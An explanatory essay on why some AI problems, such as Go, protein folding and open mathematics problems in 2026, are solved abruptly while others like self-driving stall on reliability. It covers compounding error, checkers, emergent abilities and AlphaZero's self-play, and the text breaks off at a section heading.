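# Why some AI problems are solved suddenly and others stall on the last few percent of reliability

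## What does it mean for an AI problem to fall, or to stall?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced unevenly. Computers went from losing to professional Go players to beating the best of them in about two years, and some hard mathematics benchmarks (standard sets of test problems on which researchers compare systems) went from nearly untouched to nearly solved about as fast. By contrast, cars drove themselves convincingly in demonstrations long before any company was willing to remove the human driver. Anyone who wants to forecast AI has to guess whether a given problem will be solved quickly or stall, and a good demonstration is weak evidence of which will happen.

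Alyssa Vance (2022), in *Humans are very reliable agents*, illustrates the puzzle by comparing self-driving cars with other uses of deep learning. Google started its self-driving project years before AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom. A decade after AlexNet, deep learning had transformed work on language and images, but the cars, thirteen years into development, were still in testing.

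The post is now out of date. Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, runs driverless taxis in 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). It gave about 1.53 million driverless rides in California in September 2026, according to the regulator's data (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). We still need to explain why this took so long.

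A problem *falls* when systems go from performing poorly to exceeding the required level within a year or two. It *stalls* when a convincing demonstration is followed by years of work on the remaining failures. A stalled problem may well be solved eventually. Both definitions depend on what level of performance is required.

### Nines, and how many a job needs

Engineers count reliability in nines. One nine means 90% success, two mean 99%, three mean 99.9%, and each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. According to the conversion table in *Five Nine Problems*, an essay on engineering work that has to be almost perfect, a website with one nine of availability is down for 36.5 days a year, one with two nines for 3.65 days, one with three for about nine hours, and one with five for about five minutes. Someone who visits each site once will probably find them all working. A short demonstration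 can miss failures in the same way, since a system that fails once in a hundred tries will get through twenty tries without a fault 82% of the time.

*Required reliability* is the lowest success rate at which people can use a system unsupervised for a given purpose. Dictation software that gets one word in fifty wrong is accurate enough for a shopping list but not for a prescription. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a far stricter standard, the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

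A system that handles more inputs also needs to be more reliable. *Five Nine Problems* describes a piece of code its author wrote that failed on one input in 65,536. The code was correct on more than 99.99% of inputs, but it failed within an hour of going live. However, engineers who build five nines of reliability into a product that needed only one reach the market late.

Vance's answer to the puzzle was that researchers had been measuring the wrong thing for driving. *Average-case performance* is how often a system succeeds on typical inputs, and *worst-case performance* is how badly it does on the hardest inputs it will meet. Football has both kinds of job. A striker who misses four chances and scores the fifth has played well. *AI research is a max-performance domain* gives the example of a defender, who can lose the match with a single mistake. The essay likens AI research to the striker's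 job, because a researcher can have dozens of failed projects a year and still succeed with one seminal work every few years.

Most benchmarks measure average performance, and they reach *saturation* quite early, when top scores are so high that the benchmark no longer separates systems. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best models top out at around 99.9%. The test set has only 10,000 images, so about ten errors remain, and some of those digits are ambiguous to people too. For reading digits, 99.9%, or three nines, may be as good as perfect. Vance compared this with a rough estimate for human drivers. The US has about one road death per 100 million miles, so if a driver makes 100 decisions per mile, about one decision in ten billion is fatal, which is ten nines of reliability.

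The round figure of one death per 100 million miles is close to the latest official estimate. Potter (2026), in *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History*, reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, down from 1.05 a year earlier. The figure of 100 decisions per mile is the weaker part of the estimate, and readers of the post quickly challenged it. One objected that few of a driver's decisions are life-or-death, and that most wrong ones "can easily be corrected" by the next. Another pointed out that misreading an image is a different kind of failure from causing a catastrophe, since a driver who can't make out what is ahead slows down.

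These objections are right, and they invalidate the comparison between a driver's ten nines and an image classifier's three. But the reliability requirement still holds. Measured per mile, which requires no assumptions about decisions, human drivers avoid fatal crashes with about eight nines of reliability, partly because they catch their own mistakes.

### Rules, rare events and checkers

Problems also differ in the situations a system can encounter. A *closed-rule problem* has permitted moves and a test of success that are fully specified in advance. Examples include Sudoku, Go and formal proof, in which every step must follow from stated rules. An *open-world problem* has a range of situations that nobody can list in advance. Minding a toddler is an everyday example, and driving on public roads is the one that has cost the most money.

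Open-world problems usually have a *long tail* of situations that are each rare but together make up a notable share of what a system encounters. If a car can encounter a thousand kinds of odd event, and each kind occurs once in 100,000 miles, then the car encounters one of them every 100 miles on average. Learning to handle any single kind takes care of only a thousandth of these events.

A *checker* is a fast, trustworthy procedure for telling whether an answer is right. A finished sudoku takes a minute to check, however long it took to solve. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* contrasts this with a new diet, "Eat only bison and broccoli", which takes a second to propose but would take years to test. In software, a suite of automatic tests serves as a checker, though usually an incomplete one. In formal mathematics, a proof verifier is a close to ideal checker. *Judgement tasks*,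 such as designing a diet or choosing a direction for research, are those where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

Whether a problem has fixed rules is a separate question from whether it has a checker. A program that tidies a kitchen works in an open world, yet a person can see in seconds whether the plates are in the cupboard. Go has fixed rules that determine with certainty who won at the end of the game, but nobody can quickly prove that a given mid-game move was the best one.

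### When every step must succeed

Suppose a task has *n* steps, each succeeds with probability *p*, and a single failure ruins the whole. Then the chance of finishing is *p* multiplied by itself *n* times:

chance that all *n* steps succeed = *p*^*n*

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. To complete the task 99% of the time, it needs about 99.99% accuracy per step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) calculate how long a task can be before a system's chance of success drops to one half. The length is ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps, where *p* is the accuracy per step. This gives about 7 steps at 90%, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%, so each additional nine makes the manageable task roughly ten times longer. A gain in accuracy that is hardly visible on a test of single questions can therefore greatly change what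 a system is useful for.

The formula assumes that every step is equally reliable, whatever came before, and that the system never repairs a mistake. Neither assumption holds for real systems. Sinha and colleagues gave language models a list of words with a number attached to each, then fed them one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models did the first turn almost perfectly. Yet even the best model, when answering without written-out reasoning, fell below 50% on the whole task within 15 turns. A constant 99% accuracy per turn would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. This was partly because the models made more errors once their context contained their own earlier errors. Models that reasoned before answering did not have that weakness.

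Reasoning models have trouble with length too. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, doubled the number of steps asked of two such models in four experiments. Each time, accuracy fell on the first steps, which the short and long versions shared. The longer lists that the models had to read explained much of the drop. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes a starker pattern in *agents*, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps, using tools and acting on their surroundings. An agent that reliably moves a coloured cube may fail completely when the task takes three moves in a row. Compounding alone can't explain that, since even a 90% success rate per move would give 73% over three moves.

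The evidence is harder to interpret for longer tasks. The research organisation METR estimates each agent's *time horizon*, the length of task at which it should succeed at a stated rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's results well. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, had a horizon of 59 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80%. Given the 59-minute horizon, a constant failure rate predicts about 19 minutes at 80%.

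Ord dropped his assumption of a constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), after a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton found that every model's risk of failure seemed to shrink as a task went on. Zhao has since proved that such curves cannot show that the risk shrinks, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with its own constant failure rate, can produce the same curve. The dispute matters most at high reliability, where two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give 99% horizons that differ twentyfold. So *p*^*n* is a good first approximation but a bad basis for precise claims about the last few percent.

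### When one success is enough

Now suppose that a system may try the same problem *n* times, that the attempts are independent, and that a checker picks out any correct answer. The system fails only if every attempt fails:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

A system that succeeds on 1% of attempts looks useless if it is tried once, but it has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts.

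*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on models that are now old. One model fixed 15.9% of the software bugs in a benchmark with a single attempt at each. With 250 attempts at each bug, checked by the projects' own tests, it fixed 56%. The best single-attempt score at the time was 43%.

That is a large gain, but far smaller than the formula would give if the model had the same 15.9% chance of fixing every fault. In that case, five attempts would have been enough to fix 58% of the faults, but the model fixed about 30%. The formula has to be applied to each problem separately because the model's chance of success varies between problems. Repeated attempts soon solve the problems where the model has a fair chance and don't help with those where it has none. The results of METR's runs cluster in the same way. Zhao cites an analysis in which 83% of the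 sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

Without a checker, most of the benefit of extra attempts disappears. Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts per problem from 100 to 10,000 on a set of mathematics problems. The share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They also tried automatic ways of choosing one answer per problem, using majority voting and scoring by another model. The share of problems for which the best of these methods chose a correct answer rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

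A bad checker can be of little use. If 1% of attempts are right and the checker wrongly passes 1% of the bad ones, about half of the answers it accepts are wrong. If it wrongly passes only one in 10,000 bad attempts, 99% of accepted answers are right. The gain in reliability here comes from the checker. Checkers can also get worse unnoticed, which is why *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) advises anyone who relies on automatic checking for safety to measure the checker's error rate again whenever the model that produces the answers changes.

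### One system, two verdicts

Suppose a system gets things right half the time. One user wants a formal proof, lets the system try ten times, and runs each attempt through a proof verifier. This yields a correct proof 99.9% of the time. Another user wants a trip that takes ten bookings, each depending on the one before, and nobody checks the bookings until the day of departure. The trip works out 0.1% of the time. The first user would consider the problem solved, while the second would call the system a toy, even though its success rate on a single try is the same in both cases.

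Benchmarks can report pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, or pass^k, the chance that all of them do. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) uses pass^k to measure reliability. The same system can have a high pass@k and a very low pass^k.

The second formula also assumes that failed attempts do no harm. A failed proof only uses a little computing time, but a car gets one attempt at joining the motorway, and an agent that deletes a customer's database by mistake can't simply try again. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average success rate counts a harmless formatting error and a deleted file as the same failure. They also point out that it doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails on certain known tasks from one that fails at random just as often, even though people can work around the first kind.

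### The hypothesis

All this suggests that a problem's structure determines whether it falls or stalls. Problems with fixed rules, a good checker and only minor consequences for failure should fall, because a system can try, fail and learn millions of times and needs only one success. An open-world problem should stall if it has many different rare cases, requires high reliability and has serious consequences for failure, because every step has to succeed and the remaining failures are all different.

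*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* makes the boldest prediction about which problems fall, that AI will solve every task that is solvable at all and easy to verify. A task is easy to verify when people agree on what a good answer is and checking takes seconds, works on many answers at once, tracks their quality closely and can rank them.

The hypothesis would be wrong if a problem with fixed rules and a perfect checker resisted decades of serious effort, or if an open-world problem went from poor to dependable in a year. A simpler alternative is that only the required reliability matters. Machine translation has to cope with anything anyone might write, which makes it about as open-world as a problem can be, yet millions of people use it happily because a clumsy sentence rarely hurts anybody. If such cases are common, the reliability a job requires would predict its progress better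 than whether it has fixed rules.

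## Which problems fell suddenly, and how sudden were they?

A problem can seem to be solved suddenly for several reasons. A better method may have produced a real jump in ability. Or the ability may have grown steadily for decades before passing the level people cared about. A benchmark can also make a small improvement look like a large one, because if its questions are about equally hard, a slightly better system can go from failing most of them to passing most of them. Forecasters who track the right quantity can see gradual progress approaching a threshold, but a new method gives them little warning.

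### Chess, Go and other games

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in a six-game match. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 fifteen months before, so machines seemed to have overtaken people at chess in little more than a year.

Chess ratings give a different picture. Under the Elo system, the gap between two players' ratings determines what share of the points each can expect to win:

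expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

Here *d* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. A player 200 points weaker should score 24%, and one 200 points stronger should score 76%. Mac Hack, the first program to enter human tournaments, was rated roughly 1,500 in 1967. Belle reached about 2,200, the level of a master, in 1983, and Deep Thought reached about 2,550 in 1988. Kasparov was rated about 2,800 in 1997. So computers gained a little over 40 points a year for thirty years. At that pace, a program needs more than nine years to go from scoring 24% against the champion to scoring 76%, although the news of this slow change came in the single week of the match.

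Other games took about as long. AI Impacts (2020), a research project on the future of AI, estimated that computers took over 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best players in English draughts. In StarCraft, a fast strategy video game, computers took about 20 years to get from beginner to high professional level.

Go is the usual example of an abrupt victory, but programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of human beginners to that of the best players. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) dates the first Go program to 1968 and found that programs had passed human beginners by 1987. In 2013 the best programs still needed a four-stone head start to beat a professional. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of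 the strongest players in the world, 4–1. Grace put the end of the crossing in 2017, when AlphaGo beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, and a later version then won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke.

Both descriptions of Go are right, because a real jump followed a long period of gradual improvement. In the tests that DeepMind published in 2016, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. By the Elo formula, that is a gap of more than 1,000 points, which took chess programs over 20 years to cover. Elo points in the two games are only loosely comparable, and some of the rival programs were weak. Still, the earlier trend gave no reason to expect a gap of that size from one new program. AlphaGo used a new method that combined neural networks with practice against itself.

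### Pictures and proteins

Image recognition shows how steady progress can lead people to suddenly judge a problem solved. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in labelled categories, and a system gets a photograph right if the correct label is among its five guesses. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), computers took over 14 years to match an untrained person on this task and three more to match a trained one.

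The winners of the yearly ImageNet contest had error rates of about 28% in 2010, 26% in 2011, 16% in 2012, 12% in 2013, 7% in 2014 and under 4% in 2015. Progress sped up with AlexNet, the 2012 winner, and each later winner made between a quarter and a half fewer errors than the one before. AlexNet's own gain was proportionally no larger than those of 2014 and 2015. By 2015, these yearly gains had brought the error rate below that of a researcher who had practised the task and made about 5% errors.

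Freedom to Tinker (2018), a blog on technology policy, described this as the general pattern for systems that researchers judge by error rate. The human error rate stays constant, while the machine's falls exponentially until it drops below the human rate. An exponential fall means that each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of time. If the machine's error rate halves every year, it goes from making twice as many mistakes as people to half as many in two years, with no change in its rate of improvement.

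Protein structure is a better case for a real jump. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and working out the shape by experiment can take months or years. In CASP, a contest held every two years, research teams predict the shapes of proteins from their amino acid sequences. Experimenters have already found these shapes but not yet published them. The score runs from 0 to 100 and reflects how many amino acids lie close to their true positions. The organisers regarded a score of about 90 as comparable to an experimental result. On the hardest proteins, the best median score was around 40 in 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to about 59 in 2018, and in 2020 AlphaFold 2 scored 87 on the hardest proteins and 92.4 across all proteins in the contest.

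This score gives nearly full marks to a prediction that is nearly right, so all-or-nothing scoring can't explain the rise from 59 to 87 in one round. The other teams at CASP14 had the same public data on known protein structures but were far behind. The most likely explanation is that DeepMind had found a much better method. There was a short warning, since the 2018 result had already broken with the trend.

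### When the score makes the jump

Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether sudden gains in language models are real. Jason Wei and colleagues had given the name *emergent abilities* to skills that small models lack and that appear abruptly above a certain model size. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists multi-step reasoning and specialised coding tasks among the examples.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the abruptness usually comes from the scoring. Suppose a task earns a mark only if all of its 20 steps are right. The formula *p*^*n* then gives these chances of a mark:

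| Accuracy per step | Chance that all 20 steps are right |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 98% |

A model that improves from 80% to 90% per step gains only 11 points on the whole task. When it improves from 90% to 99%, it gains 70. Anyone who looks only at the final column sees a long period of failure and then a leap, even if accuracy per step rose smoothly throughout. (The gain from 90% to 99% is admittedly the harder one, since it removes nine errors in ten.)

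Schaeffer and colleagues tested this by rescoring the same outputs with partial credit, and most of the jumps turned into smooth curves. They also reviewed the emergent abilities that others had claimed on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks. More than 92% of these appeared under just two scoring rules, both of which count an answer as entirely right or entirely wrong. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues still allowed that some jumps could be genuine and asked researchers to look for them inside the models.

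Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) replied most directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 language models of different sizes, tested them on 12 sets of questions, and plotted the scores against each model's *pre-training loss*, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word of ordinary text. On eight of the sets, scores improved smoothly from the start. On the other four, which consisted of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores were no better than guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to rise.

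For the two sets of exam questions, Du and colleagues also measured the probability that the model gave to the correct answer, which has no cut-off between right and wrong. The turning point stayed in the same place, so the scoring rule can't have caused it. However, scores climbed gradually after the loss fell below 2.2. Progress on these tasks started suddenly, but they don't count as problems that fell suddenly, because a problem has fallen only once it is solved.

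*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) disagrees with both camps. It repeated the same training many times, changing only the random starting point. As the models grew, the skill appeared abruptly in some series of runs and improved linearly in others. At any given size, a model tended either to learn the skill or to miss it, and the chance of learning it rose smoothly with size. On this account, a jump in one series of runs is real, even though the average over many series would show none. AI companies train very few models of the largest size, so they would see the jump rather than the average. The evidence comes from small models and from larger ones with some of their parameters reset, because repeating a full-scale training run many times costs too much.

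*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* provides some evidence that sudden jumps can be real. Several continuous measures of a model's behaviour, including its vocabulary and the length of the words it produced, changed abruptly at the same moment. The scoring method can't explain these changes, though the models were much smaller than those that solve famous problems.

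*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if Schaeffer and colleagues are right that a finer measure of the task shows a smooth curve. For many purposes the all-or-nothing score is the one that counts, so the leap in usefulness is real. A proof with one invalid step out of 20 proves nothing, and a program that almost compiles doesn't run. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a similar point, that the choice of score has to reflect what mastering the task means. Still, Schaeffer and colleagues' 2023 argument shows that a forecaster who had measured accuracy per step could have predicted many of these leaps.

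### Benchmarks that filled up in about a year

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, launched Tier 4 of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025. It consists of research-level mathematics problems with definite answers, and the best model at the time solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported a score of 98% for the new model. A Chinese news report, 李 (2026), *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分*, gives the more exact figure of 97.6%. Epoch had revised the tier in the meantime, so the early and late scores don't cover quite the same questions.

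Scores also rose quickly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The best score was 8% in January 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% using tools. The models of early 2025 answered without tools, which may explain some of the difference.

Scores on both tests started low partly because of the tests' design. Humanity's Last Exam excluded questions that the leading models of the day could already answer, which pushed the first scores towards zero however capable those models were in general. Epoch sorts FrontierMath into tiers by difficulty, so problems within a tier are closer in difficulty than those across the whole benchmark.

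Such a narrow range of difficulty can make a test score rise suddenly even when models improve steadily. If a model solves every problem up to some level of difficulty and none beyond it, the score goes from zero to full marks in the time models take to progress from the easiest problem to the hardest. That could be one year for a narrow range or ten years for a wide one.

The gain on Tier 4 mostly did not carry over to a harder set of problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI models 68 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. Bloom had picked them from 652 open ones for their interest and difficulty. Each model worked alone with a budget of $300 per problem and had to produce a proof or disproof that a computer could check. GPT-6 Astra, which had nearly completed Tier 4, solved two of the 68 problems (3%), and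 the other four models solved none.

Broader measures also moved less. Epoch combines many benchmarks into one capabilities index. According to Lee's figures in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Astra scored 166 at its release, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Epoch described a nine-point rise between two Google models that autumn as a big jump. Astra set a record of 170 on the mathematics part of the index, so its gain in mathematics was probably larger than its gain overall. But neither score is evidence of a break as large as AlphaGo's.

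Video games offer a cleaner test, because the same game often has several difficulty levels. In Slay the Spire, the player builds a deck of cards and fights up a tower, and a single run can take hundreds of decisions. *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?* (Chen, 2026) reports that leading models could barely beat the game only months before October 2026. By October, they won more than 90% of runs at the base difficulty. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) puts Astra's win rate at that level at 98%. At the hardest difficulty, Astra won 17% of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, while the other models won almost none. The best human players win an estimated 85% at the hardest difficulty.

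Epoch's results at the base difficulty suggest that the game fell in six months, but at the hardest difficulty models had only begun to win occasionally. Long games also magnify small gains, since one bad decision near the end can lose the whole run. Memorised advice might have helped the models, because the game is nearly ten years old and players have written a great deal about it, so Epoch also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's hardest setting, compared with about 95% for top humans. Prior knowledge therefore can't fully explain the models' success, although that setting is easier than the original's.

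A model's score can depend as much on the test setup as on the difficulty of the problems. OpenAI reported 99.9% for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported 62.7% in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, using its standard harness, the software through which a model takes the test and carries its notes forward. How sudden the progress on these puzzles looks therefore depends on which figure is used.

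One recent benchmark shows a sudden jump with a clear cause. Models play the same opening section of the board game Earthborne Rangers ten times and can take notes between games, which tests whether they learn. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports that early models stayed well below expert humans and hardly improved with practice. Astra's scores then shot up because it had worked out how to exploit a card that lets a player skip much of the game's difficulty with travel and fatigue. The best human player had also found this trick, but earlier models had used the card without getting its full benefit. When Epoch banned the card and reran several other leading models, their scores hardly changed.

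One good idea produced most of that spike. Ideas also caused the jumps in performance with AlphaGo and AlphaFold 2, but those ideas came from the researchers who built the systems.

### The mathematics of 2026

In mid-2025, AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. In the Epoch AI interview *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time*, the Toronto mathematician Daniel Litt called that level a good baseline for what to expect of the leading models, apart from a few open problems that AI had resolved or helped resolve.

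The famous problems began to fall the next year. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July the mathematician Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample that Claude Fable 5 had found to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra. On 1 August OpenAI announced results on ten more problems.

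On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) analysed the release four days later, by which time OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired fourteen others. OpenAI counted 63% of the problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Of the results, 42% came with complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro use, so they didn't depend on huge teams of agents.

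The results stunned mathematicians. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Tim Santens said one of them had seemed "complete science fiction". It concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann published in 1859. The hypothesis is about the points where the zeta function equals zero, which determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip, and Riemann conjectured that all of them sit on its centre line. Before October, mathematicians had ruled out only a thin, narrowing sliver at the edges, whereas OpenAI's model ruled out a quarter of the strip.

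The rest followed within seven weeks. On 20 November, Alpöge, of Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's internal Claude models. Three days later, Anthropic released a proof of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, which computer scientists had treated since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP. *167 Years, Then a Week* (Herbst, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its own proof of the same conjecture a few hours later.

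A list of successes, however, is poor evidence about the pace of progress. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a warning by the mathematician Terence Tao that companies announce successes and not failures, so nobody knows how many problems they tried. The best remedy is to fix the list of problems before counting how many were solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and checked how many of the top 100 had been resolved. In the six months before December 2026, 32 were resolved, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 combined, and the annual rate rose about seventyfold. The previous record for a single year was four.

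Counting how often papers mention a problem measures its fame, which is only loosely related to its difficulty. But this method does address Tao's main worry, because AI companies had no say in which problems it selected. Another list gives a similar impression. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI's October release included 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems ranked as the most important.

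Most of the AI results were general proofs. This is evidence against the idea that the speed comes mainly from AI being good at searching for counterexamples, where a single lucky find settles the question. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech and colleagues found almost the same share, 78 of 372, in OpenAI's release.

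The apparent jump in mathematical ability may have been a steady gain that crossed a threshold. Open problems are all-or-nothing tests because one bad step invalidates a proof, so a modest gain in accuracy per step can turn a system that never finishes a long proof into one that often does. The translation of existing proofs into Lean looks like an example. Meta's attempt to translate 26 textbooks, released in May 2026, turned out to be full of errors. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that by early September Anthropic's agents had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and that by November they could do it in 30 hours.

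Other evidence also favours a threshold. Two rival companies proved VP ≠ VNP within hours of each other, which would be a strange coincidence if the proof had required one rare insight. The proofs also seem to rely heavily on existing tools. Roman Sauer recognised a trick from his own work, and two papers that rely on it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. The paper on the zeta function described its contribution as making two known methods work together.

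However, the number theorist Frank Calegari wrote that nobody had imagined anyone would prove that October result without also proving the full Riemann hypothesis. Steady progress through known stages would not have surprised experts in that way. A jump inside the companies is also hard to rule out, because they don't publish the scores of their unreleased models.

So many open problems may have been solved at around the same time because mathematicians had already solved the ones within their reach. The remaining problems were all beyond what people had managed, but perhaps many were only slightly beyond it. A system that moved a little past the best humans could then solve many of them at once. Similarly, a slightly better model can gain a lot on Humanity's Last Exam, which excluded questions that earlier models could answer.

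The range above that line is wide, though. OpenAI's model solved 372 of the about 4,000 problems it was given, a success rate of 9%, compared with 45% in an earlier, smaller announcement. About two thirds of the 100 most-discussed problems in djbinder's ranking went unsolved in those six months.

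## Why can problems with fixed rules or checkable answers fall so fast?

In Go, chess and formal mathematics, a computer can judge results without human help, so a system can practise alone as fast as its hardware allows. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned chess this way. It began by playing at random and overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, within four hours.

### AlphaZero's loop

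Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) described the method in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search procedure and repeats four steps:

1. The network looks at a position and makes two guesses. One is a probability for each possible move, **p**. The other is an estimate of how the game will end, *v*, on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
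2. The search tests those guesses by exploring 800 continuations from the position. It favours moves that the network thinks likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried much. The network estimates the value of each new position, and the search averages these values along the path that led there. Promising moves get more visits, and the share of visits that each move receives becomes a new set of probabilities, **π**.
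3. The program plays a whole game against itself, using **π** to choose the moves for both sides. At the end, the rules give the true result *z*, which is −1, 0 or +1.
4. Training adjusts the network so that **p** moves closer to **π** and *v* moves closer to *z*. The adjusted network then plays the next games.

In the fourth step, training minimises this quantity for each position:

error = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p**

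The first part is smallest when the network predicts the result correctly. The second is smallest when its first guess at a move matches what the search found. (The full formula has a third term, which keeps the network's parameters small.)

The loop improves because **π** is usually better than **p**. The network may misjudge a position but correctly judge the positions a few moves later, when the consequences are on the board. If the search reaches the end of the game, the rules determine who won, so no judgement is needed. Averaging over many positions also cancels out some of the network's errors. Once the network has learned to predict what the search found, the next search starts from better guesses and gets further. Without the actual results of games, the network and the search could reinforce each other's errors.

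Silver and Hassabis (2017) noted in *AlphaGo Zero* that each round improves the Go-only predecessor only slightly. The rounds follow one another so quickly that outsiders see a leap.

Silver and colleagues then played AlphaZero against a strong program in chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, with 100 games in each match. It beat Stockfish at chess with 28 wins, 72 draws and no losses. In shogi it won 90 games and lost eight. In Go it won 60–40 against a version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days, which was weaker than the later 40-day version. The three versions of AlphaZero used the same algorithm and almost the same settings, and each started with only the rules of its game. In chess, AlphaZero examined about 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million, so it won by judging positions better rather than by calculating faster.

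### Why practice costs so little

AlphaZero had an exact simulator because the rules of chess fully determine the position after each move. It used these rules to work out each new position, recognise the end of the game and score the result. Anything it learned in practice games therefore also held in a real match.

This made data easy to generate. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours of training. A person who finished one game every hour, day and night, would need about 5,000 years to play as many. The hardware was expensive (5,000 of Google's specialised chips generated the games), but nobody had to label any data, and a lost game did no harm.

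The number of possible positions mattered surprisingly little to how fast AlphaZero learned. Chess has about 10^47 positions and shogi about 10^71, according to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), yet AlphaZero overtook the best shogi program in less than two hours, half the time it needed for chess. The shogi program may have been a weaker opponent, since shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions. Still, a problem with fixed rules can fall within hours even when it is far too large for any computer to search completely, provided that what a network learns from some positions applies to the others.

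Self-play also provides an opponent of the right strength. By the Elo formula, a player rated 2,000 points below its opponent should score about one point in 100,000 games. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024) points out that a beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would probably never win, and so get no reward to learn from. A program that plays itself wins half of the decisive games at every stage, so it can always use the results to learn which moves worked better.

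Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017) found the same benefit outside board games in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*. They put simulated bodies into simple contests in a three-dimensional world, where the bodies learned through self-play to run, block, duck and tackle, although the rules described none of these skills.

Practice without human examples also removes the limit that imitation puts on skill. The first AlphaGo learned partly by imitating strong amateurs. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own* (2017), the computer scientist Satinder Singh said that a system that learns by imitating people can at best learn to imitate them. AlphaGo Zero used no human games. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

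### From games to mathematics and code

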